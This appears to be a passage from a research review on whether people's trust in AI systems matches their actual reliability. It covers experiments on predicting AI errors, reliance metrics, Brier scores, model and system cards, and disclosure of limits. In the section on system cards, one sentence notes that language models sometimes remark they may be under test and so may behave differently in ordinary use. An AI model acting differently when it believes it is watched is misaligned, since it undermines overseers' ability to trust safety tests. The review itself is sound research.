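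Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their estimate of how it would do on another. In the paper's regressions, their estimates rose about 13 points more after they saw ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems than after they saw it solve one of the easiest, and fell about five points more after they saw it fail one of the easiest than after they saw it fail one of the hardest.

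Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer to human choices than to the AI's own. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rating an AI that looks for people took off about 12 extra points if it missed someone a human would easily have seen.

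Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones, but found little evidence of this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

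The study could reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Participants who saw errors on simple diagrams also became slightly more pessimistic about how useful AI would be to them. People may well judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, without those beliefs changing what they do by much.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

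Expertise in a task does not necessarily help people see where an AI will fail at it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" separates tasks where AI improves people's work from those where it makes it worse.

The researchers randomly gave consultants no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with some training in writing prompts. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks related to developing and marketing a new shoe, which pretests had shown GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet for this case looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong without a lot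 of guidance.

| Group | Quality inside the frontier (out of 10) | Correct answers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with training | 5.86 | 60.0% |

The training helped slightly on tasks inside the frontier, but the trained consultants did worst on the case outside it, although the performance gap between the two GPT-4 groups there was only marginally significant. They also spent the least time on that case. Perhaps learning to use the tool well made them more willing to rely on it. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when they were wrong, so a manager might not have caught the mistake either.

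The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, and a current model might solve the case easily. The researchers also used only one case, chosen because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the results show how much using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities can harm consultants' work, but not how often consultants do this. Different people did the shoe and brand tasks, so the experiment can't show whether success with the shoe would have led anyone to trust GPT-4 with the brands.

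### First impressions

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed the same people from one task to another. The 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), plan travel (60%) and answer questions about pictures (90%), in varying orders. In each of ten rounds per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

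Participants carried their beliefs over from one task to the next. Their first estimate in a new task, made before they had seen the AI do any of it, was 3 to 4 points higher for every 10 points higher their final estimate had been in the previous task. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may be more likely to be good at another. But the carry-over was misleading here, because the assistant's accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in the next.

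Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so a first impression can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident, gives that belief the weight of ten observations, and then sees the AI succeed three times in ten. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 55% confident, since (8 + 3)/20 = 55%. If she moves only half as far, she ends up at 67.5%.

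This is evidence that early beliefs last, but not that an early error does more damage than a late one. The researchers placed errors at random within each task and cite other work in which people gave the most weight to the latest result.

Participants also saw the AI's answer in every round, even when they hadn't used it. In ordinary life, someone who gives up on a system stops seeing its successes. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had given useless answers. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw stranger mistakes, like answering that question by recommending baby food.

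Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to Dewey rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3%, but these percentages represent only about six and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so a few bad examples were enough to lead parents into Gans's abstention trap.

### Error patterns that people can learn

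People can learn where a system fails if the pattern is simple enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They studied it with a game in which players inspect objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. Players can instead press a button that works out the answer but earns nothing, so accepting pays only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

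In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to reject Marvin's answers about small red circles, then wrongly accepted its answers about small blue ones, and only worked out after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. On average, players got closer to the best possible strategy the longer they played.

People did worse when the boundary was more complex, for example when Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles. They also generally did worse when objects had more visible features, perhaps because more features allow more possible rules. Three features with two values each allow 12 rules like "small and circle" and 66 pairs of such rules. Ten features allow 180 rules and over 16,000 pairs.

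Players also found the pattern in Marvin's failures more easily when those failures were consistent. If Marvin always fails on a certain kind of object, a single success on a small circle rules out the theory that it fails on small circles. If it fails on that kind only 90% of the time, one success doesn't rule out the theory, and the player needs more examples to find the pattern.

Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so typical users may learn more slowly than the remaining players did, and would rarely get such quick and reliable feedback. The limits of language models are even harder to learn, because the narrow, intermittent failures that Kelly and colleagues found are nearly the opposite of a simple and consistent boundary.

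### Should systems fail where people expect?

If people learn some error patterns more easily than others, developers could try to build systems that fail in predictable places, even if they fail more often. Marvin's payoffs show when that would be worth it. The figures compare average earnings per object, in cents, for a system that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably and one that is right 80% of the time and fails only on small circles.

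| System and user | An error costs 4 cents | An error costs 16 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, unpredictable errors | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% accurate, user knows where it fails | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 80% accurate, user accepts everything | 2.4 | 0.0 |

When errors are serious, the unpredictable system would have to be 96% accurate to match the predictable one. But the predictable system is worse until users learn the pattern, so it is worth having only if they do learn it.

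Making a system fail where people fail is a different proposal, and it would reduce performance much more. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned maths problems to either a person or ChatGPT. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while ChatGPT got 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, the best policy is to give people the easy problems and ChatGPT the hard ones, for a success rate of 72%. An AI with the human pattern of failures would be easy to predict, but it would lose ChatGPT's advantage on hard problems, and the success rate would fall to about 50% however the problems were assigned.

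People can predict a system's failures even when those failures aren't humanlike. Anthis and colleagues distinguish how well failures match people's prior expectations from how easily people can see the pattern in them. They point out that calculators are nothing like people but cause no confusion. They suggest that errors on simple diagrams did little extra harm in their experiment because both patterns of errors were easy to spot. This is plausible, but they compared average bids, which can't show whether participants had learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong.

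Changing what people expect of a system may be easier than changing the system. Dreyfuss and Raux presented ChatGPT to some participants with a name and a typewriter effect, and to others as a "black box". After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34% of the first group gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of the second. The share who chose the best policy was 55% in the first group and 73% in the second. The black-box presentation did not reduce what the system could do, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

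Developers can also fix the weaknesses that users are most likely to run into. In the calculus example, it makes more sense to teach the second model single-variable calculus than to remove its ability to do multivariable calculus. Because people's extrapolations are fairly predictable, a tool like BERT could help find questions that users would wrongly expect a model to get right. Improving the model's answers to those questions first would take effort away from other improvements, but it wouldn't require making the model less capable.

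## How can one tell whether trust matches capability?

Suppose a developer publishes reliability figures for each kind of task, as Gans recommends, and wants to know whether users' trust now matches them. The developer has to compare what users expect with how often the system succeeds, not just check whether trust has gone up or down. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, which can give different answers.

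### Three measures of trust calibration

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on experiments that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do, and identifies three ways of measuring success.

The most common method is to compare users' trust in better and worse systems. Researchers might give one group a system that is right 90% of the time and another group a system that is right 60% of the time. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers count this as calibration. But this comparison can't show whether either group trusts its system too much or too little. If the groups expect success rates of 98% and 92%, both overtrust their systems, the second group by 32 points. If they expect 58% and 52%, both undertrust their systems, although the gap between the groups is still six points.

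Wischnewski and colleagues report that people generally trust more reliable systems more, but that in some studies they overtrusted the unreliable systems and undertrusted the reliable ones. A relative comparison, which checks only whether trust rises with reliability, would count those people as calibrated.

Other researchers correlate trust with reliability. The survey presents this as the better method, but a perfect correlation shows only that trust rises in a straight line as reliability rises. In this invented example, all three users have a correlation of exactly 1.

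| User | Trust in a 60% reliable system | In a 70% system | In an 80% system | In a 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Overtrusts every system | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Overreacts to differences | 15% | 40% | 65% | 90% |

The remaining measure, which 18 of the papers used, compares people's behaviour with ideal reliance. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images participants should hand over, so that handing over 18 might count as overtrust and handing over ten as undertrust. This distinguishes overtrust from undertrust, but participants may have handed over images just to save effort. The total also doesn't show whether they handed over the right ones. The method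 is hard to apply to systems like self-driving cars, whose users can't accept or reject each decision separately.

A score of five out of seven on a trust questionnaire has no obvious equivalent in percentage points, so it is hard to subtract capability from trust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1 and responds when the gap gets too large. After 15 sessions, they concluded that the difference between the two scores was a poor criterion, partly because the estimate of the system's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task at hand. Researchers can avoid converting between scales by asking users how likely the system is to succeed at a particular task, which gives t(c) directly.

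### What kind of help did people get?

Wischnewski and colleagues also sort attempts to calibrate trust along four dimensions. One is whether the attempt happens during use of the system or before or after it. Another is whether it is static, giving everyone the same information, or adapts to signs that a user is relying on the system too much or too little. A third is whether it describes the system's performance or describes its process and leaves users to work out what that implies about performance.

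The last dimension is whether the resulting trust is warranted. A good reputation or a humanlike manner can raise trust without making the system more reliable. If users trusted the system too little to begin with, a friendly voice might bring their trust closer to its capability by luck, and the experiment would look like a success. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with a worse system. Useful information should lower trust in the worse system, but a friendly voice would probably still raise it.

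### Calibrated, but unaware of the limit

Meteorologists have a well-developed way of judging probability forecasts, the Brier score, which can also be used to judge a user's predictions about an AI system. Before each case, the user states the probability p that the system will succeed. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

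The score splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose the user states the probability Pₖ in nₖ of the N cases, and the system succeeds in a share sₖ of those. Its success rate over all cases is s. Then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (sₖ − Pₖ)²

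resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (sₖ − s)²

uncertainty = s × (1 − s)

Calibration error, which meteorologists call "reliability", is how far the user's stated probabilities are from the system's success rates in the cases given each probability. Resolution is how well the user's statements separate cases where the system does well from cases where it does badly. Uncertainty depends only on the system's overall success rate, so the user can't affect it. Lee and See use "resolution" slightly differently, to mean how widely trust varies. In the Brier version, resolution depends only on how well the stated numbers sort the cases, regardless of their size.

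The bookkeeper's invoice program is 99% reliable on the routine 95% of her work and 50% reliable on the rest, which makes it 96.55% reliable overall. Uncertainty is therefore 0.9655 × 0.0345 ≈ 0.0333, whatever she says.

| What the bookkeeper says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.55% for every invoice | 0 | 0 | 0.0333 |
| 99% for routine invoices, 50% for unusual ones | 0 | 0.0114 | 0.0219 |
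| 79% for routine invoices, 30% for unusual ones | 0.0400 | 0.0114 | 0.0619 |

If a program is right 96.55% of the time overall, a bookkeeper who always gives it a 96.55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 99% or 50% depending on how often the program is right under the conditions at hand, but only this second bookkeeper knows when the program is less reliable. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry any information.

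The bookkeeper who is always 20 points too pessimistic has the worst score, but her mistake is the easiest to fix. Adding 20 points to each of her estimates would make them as good as those of the best forecaster in the table. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical adjustment can correct calibration but can't improve resolution, so the bookkeeper who always says 96.55% needs to learn which invoices are difficult.

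The best two scores differ by only 0.011 because unusual invoices are rare. If half the invoices are unusual, the same statements score 0.239 and 0.130. The bookkeeper who says 96.55% is then no longer calibrated, because the program gets only 74.5% right. Someone who knows how reliable the program is on each kind of invoice stays calibrated whatever the mix of invoices.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

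Many experiments measure trust through questionnaires, behaviour or both, and the two measures often disagree. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

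One reason is that the questions are broad. A typical questionnaire comes after the task and asks about the system as a whole, while behaviour depends on the case at hand. Some questions also have little to do with reliability. In an experiment described below, one of the four trust items was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

Another reason is that decisions have thresholds. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, accepting Marvin's advice was worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. A player who thinks Marvin is 81% reliable and one who thinks it is 99% reliable should both accept. If a player's trust falls from 99% to 81%, her questionnaire answers may change a lot while her behaviour stays the same, but a further fall to 79% may change her behaviour completely. Researchers can learn more from behaviour if they vary the stakes or ask for bids,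 as Anthis and colleagues did.

The experiment with drivers in familiar and unfamiliar cities suggested that self-confidence also affects behaviour. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers still often use the same figure, such as how often people follow the AI, to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

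Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single score for this can mislead, because it can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and something makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. They make the appropriate choice 4 points more often because they follow more good advice, and 1 point less often because they follow more bad advice, so their score rises by 3 points.

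This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two skills by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios:

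- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In one experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, although average trust ratings barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

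The experiment was too small to rule out that the explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than that, because otherwise people would also have rejected bad advice less often. But judging by the reported test statistic, the data would also fit a drop of about 10 points in relative self-reliance, their measure of how well people reject bad advice.

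The choice of reviews is also a problem. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. People working alone were right about 55% of the time. Someone who knew both figures but couldn't spot the AI's errors should have followed its advice every time. She would have scored 100% for accepting good advice and 0% for rejecting bad advice, even though her trust matched the AI's overall accuracy.

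### The right amount of reliance in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by judging decisions on what someone could have known at the time. Following a system that is 95% reliable isn't overreliance just because the system turns out to be wrong in a particular case.

They also distinguish relying on a system too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the bookkeeper and her program disagree about 100 invoices, and exactly one of them is right about each. The program is right about 45 of the 50 printed invoices, and she is right about 40 of the 50 handwritten ones. If she follows the program on the printed invoices and her own judgment on the handwritten ones, she gets 85 right.

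If she instead follows the program on 50 invoices picked at random, she relies on it just as often but gets only 50 right. She would get 55 right by following it every time. But if she follows it on all the printed invoices and ten of the handwritten ones, she relies on it too often and still gets 79 right.

Let R be the best achievable score, B a bookkeeper's actual score, and Rᵐ the best score possible for someone who follows the program as often as she does. Guo and colleagues call R − Rᵐ the reliance loss and Rᵐ − B the discrimination loss. The bookkeeper who picks at random has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 35. The one who follows the program on ten handwritten invoices has a reliance loss of 6 and a discrimination loss of 0. To make studies comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by R minus the score from always following the program or always following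 one's own judgment, whichever is higher.

The researchers applied this to a later experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. The main analysis exaggerates how well anyone could have done, because it treats each answer as predictable from what people saw, but the researchers report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

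This suggests that transparency measures may not help much if they only change users' overall level of trust. A warning that makes users 10% more sceptical about everything would reduce how much they rely on the system without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

### A test of the whole range

To test whether people's trust in the invoice program matches its reliability across the full range of invoices it handles, researchers would first divide the invoices into types that a bookkeeper could recognise in advance, such as printed, handwritten and foreign-language. Then they would measure the program's reliability on each type. They would need about 400 invoices to estimate a success rate near 50% to within five points.

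Participants would use the program for a while on an ordinary mix of work, so that they formed impressions from its track record, as real users do. The researchers would randomly give some participants a list of the program's limits and others nothing. A third group could get a reassuring text of the same length with no information about reliability, to check that any change in trust came from the list's content.

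The test should include equal numbers of invoices from each condition, because an ordinary mix contains so few difficult ones. For the two calibrated bookkeepers in the earlier table, the difference in scores would reach twice its standard error after about 400 invoices from the ordinary mix, but after only about 40 from an even mix.

Some test cases should come from conditions that participants haven't seen, and some from outside the range the program was designed for, such as contracts or medical bills. The program should succeed at some of these and fail at others. If it failed at all of them, a participant who distrusts anything unfamiliar would appear to know the program's limits.

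Researchers should choose cases by condition, such as routine or unusual, not by whether the program got them right. Suppose they instead sampled from the ordinary mix of invoices so that half the program's entries were wrong, much as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. The program would then be right on only about 78% of the routine invoices in the test and 3% of the unusual ones. A bookkeeper who correctly expected its usual accuracy of 99% and 50% would seem to overtrust it badly on both.

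Before seeing the program's answer for each invoice, participants would state the probability that it will be correct. If they saw the answer first, the test could not separate knowledge of the program's limits from skill at spotting mistakes. Paying them according to the Brier score would mean they earn the most, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. They would also choose whether to rely on the program, with money at stake. They would get no feedback until the end, because they would learn something about that condition from each result. Stating probabilities might make people more careful than usual, so some participants should only make the choice.

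The researchers could then report t(c) − r(c) separately for every condition, along with the discrimination loss.

Existing studies have some of these features. Dreyfuss and Raux collected predictions across a wide range of difficulty. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares trust judgments with a system's measured performance. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned a game in which about 100 people share a sorting job with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces. Players can change the robot's share of the work at any time and rate their trust after every 20 pieces. This design would put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. But the robot's capability stays the same within each round, so the game wouldn't test whether players know where a single system fails.

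### Does it hold outside the laboratory?

Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, which included 61 laboratory studies and 40 online ones. Their search ended in November 2022, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a field test of trust calibration since. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI over three waves, but it draws on their own perceptions, which can't show whether their trust matched the AI's reliability. In the more recent review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

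People at work have deadlines, real consequences and months of experience with a system, any of which could change how they use information about its limits. But a field study could not easily cover the full range of cases, because difficult ones are rare in ordinary work and researchers cannot ethically make a driver's automation fail on a real road. A practical compromise would be to test people's knowledge of the limits with selected cases, then observe whether the same people use that knowledge at work.

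## Does describing a system's limits before use help?

Developers who have measured a system's reliability can tell people about its limits before they start using it. The maker of the bookkeeper's invoice program, for example, could publish four kinds of information:

- what the program is for (reading invoices, not contracts)
- how reliable it is in each condition (99% on routine invoices, 50% on unusual ones)
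- known failures (it often reads a handwritten 7 as a 1)
- untested areas (nobody has tried it on invoices in Arabic)

Untested areas are easy to leave out of a system's documentation. If the documentation for an invoice-processing program doesn't mention Arabic invoices, a bookkeeper can't tell whether the program handles them well or nobody has checked.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a standard document, a model card, with each model. The template has nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises. One covers the model's intended uses and the out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with them. Another breaks down performance by the factors that affect it and by combinations of them. Combinations matter because a model that detects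 smiles could do well on men and on older people but badly on older men.

Many real cards are much less informative. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 27% of the completed limitations sections covered the model itself, and 30% covered its data. In the top 100 cards, 89% of these sections included disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". A disclaimer like that doesn't help a user tell a safe case from a risky one.

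Model cards also suit a system with one task, such as a smile detector, better than a language model, which people use for many tasks. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose AI and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Developers of leading language models now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, that cover a model's abilities and its behavior in safety tests.

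The results of such safety tests would be useful to a company that lets a model work on the company's computers, but they would not help a bookkeeper judge whether the model can read a handwritten bill. Language models' output also sometimes includes remarks that they may be undergoing a test, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### What can a user learn from a card?

A card can be simple, break down accuracy by condition, and still be hard to use. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people a card for a system that looks for traffic lights in photos of roads. It included these figures:

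| Kind of photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| Few people on foot | 76% |
| A road without cars | 83% |
| Taken by day or under cloud | 75% |

The lowest figure is for photos with one to four traffic lights. But a user is trying to find out whether a photo has any, so she can't use that figure directly without already knowing the answer.

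She can still learn something from the card by working backwards from the system's answer. Suppose half the photos have one to four lights and the other half have none. The system will report a light in 62% of the first half and 14% of the second, so it is right 82% of the time when it reports a light but only 69% of the time when it reports none. Few users would do this calculation, so it would be better to give them those two figures, which they can apply as soon as they see the system's answer.

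### What European law will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

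The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 13 is written for organisations and professionals who use a system in their work, not for the public. A hospital would receive the instructions, but its patients might never see them. The article also doesn't explicitly require a list of untested conditions. The bookkeeper's program probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

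### Predicting success on tasks nobody has tested

No card can list every task people might give a language model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a method, ADeLe, that instead predicts a model's reliability from a profile of its abilities. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

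The method describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual a task is. A language model follows written rubrics to score a question's demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers scored 16,108 questions this way and gave them to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

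Suppose there were only four scales, and a model's abilities on them were 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above its ability of 2. Users could easily misread these scores, because a model with an ability of 4 still gets about half of the questions at level 4 wrong, which is far too many for most work.

The researchers trained a small statistical program to estimate each model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 demand scores and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They evaluated the program using AUROC, which measures how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does giving the model's average accuracy for every question.

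| Language model | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

These predictions are much better than an average, but they get worse as the questions become less like those already tested. This is a problem for users, who most need predictions about unfamiliar tasks. The predictions worsen most for models that reason at length before answering, like o1. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of varied and very difficult questions in their data, which more testing could fix.

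Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy at predicting how models like GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems to be the 0.88 in the table, which is for new questions from familiar tasks and isn't the share of predictions that were right.

More recent work suggests that predicting performance in unfamiliar settings is still hard. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used the content of questions to improve predictions within a setting, but describe prediction across settings as a central open challenge. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found a further difficulty with agents, which is that models ranked differently on benchmark abilities than on performance while carrying out tasks. Using both measures predicted scores on banking tasks better than using benchmark abilities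 alone.

Ability profiles will probably also miss very narrow failures. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, models often failed one of four closely related questions but answered the other three correctly. Such questions would tend to have similar demand scores, so a profile would predict similar results for all of them. Zhou and colleagues tested only how well the profiles predict a model's success, not whether seeing a profile helps people trust the model more appropriately.

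### Does a stated accuracy survive experience?

Telling people about a system's limits helps only if they use the information, and they may trust their own experience more. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,994 people, who predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

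Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Others got no figure. The model made the same predictions for everyone. After 20 cases, participants learned how many they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. Participants then did another 20 cases.

In the first half, people followed the model more if they had read that its accuracy was high. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, but only 1.4% in the second half. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference in either half.

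Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first 20 cases. When it got them all right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more afterwards than people who had read 60%. When it got only 55% right, that difference disappeared, but people who had read 90% still followed it more than people who had read 50%. Seeing a model do badly therefore weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but doesn't always remove it.

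Someone who sees a model get 11 of 20 cases right can reasonably abandon a stated accuracy of 90%, because a model that accurate would do so badly in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20. But 16 right out of 20 is weak evidence against the stated figure, because a 90% accurate model would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. The stated figures came from 500 earlier cases, and adding 16 successes in 20 to 450 in 500 gives 89.6%. Someone who read 90% should therefore have barely changed her mind, as long as the new cases were like the old ones.

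Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment and suggest that people may be irrational to rely so heavily on the accuracy they observe in a few trials. But discounting a developer's accuracy figure can be sensible when people's own cases may differ from the ones the developer tested. A single figure doesn't help them judge whether their cases differ.

People may also trust a model more simply because they are given a figure for its accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. They trusted the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than tossing a coin when half the reviews are fake. Explaining the figure as a frequency mostly removed this effect.

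People who understand a system's accuracy figure may still not act on it. A study by He and Buijsman found that familiar analogies could make a system's accuracy easier to understand, but weren't enough to make people rely on the system appropriately in loan decisions. The researchers suspect that participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability.

### Telling people about a limitation

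In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested whether describing a limitation improves trust calibration. Each of the 418 UK participants saw 15 images of skin lesions with the output of an AI system that judges whether a lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The output included a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the image matched the system's training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the system.

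Everyone read about the system's overall accuracy. The researchers then randomly gave each participant one of five introductions:

| Introduction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low information | None |
| Positive | Two confident predictions |
| Negative | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitation | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can change the output a lot |

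Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. For every case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus, but participants didn't see the correct diagnoses during the task.

The introduction describing the AI's limits seems to have raised trust. The average trust rating was 73% in the group that received it and 67% in the low-information group, and participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy differed by about the same amount. This didn't clearly make trust better or worse calibrated, because no group's average trust differed reliably from the AI's accuracy on the cases that group saw.

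The researchers also measured how far each person's ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance. The limitation and low-information groups differed reliably on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The groups did not differ reliably on a general trust questionnaire after accounting for participants' backgrounds and their general tendency to trust AI. Seeing positive rather than negative examples also made no difference.

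The set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust during the task, and the introductions explained another 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experience matter more than the information they receive beforehand.

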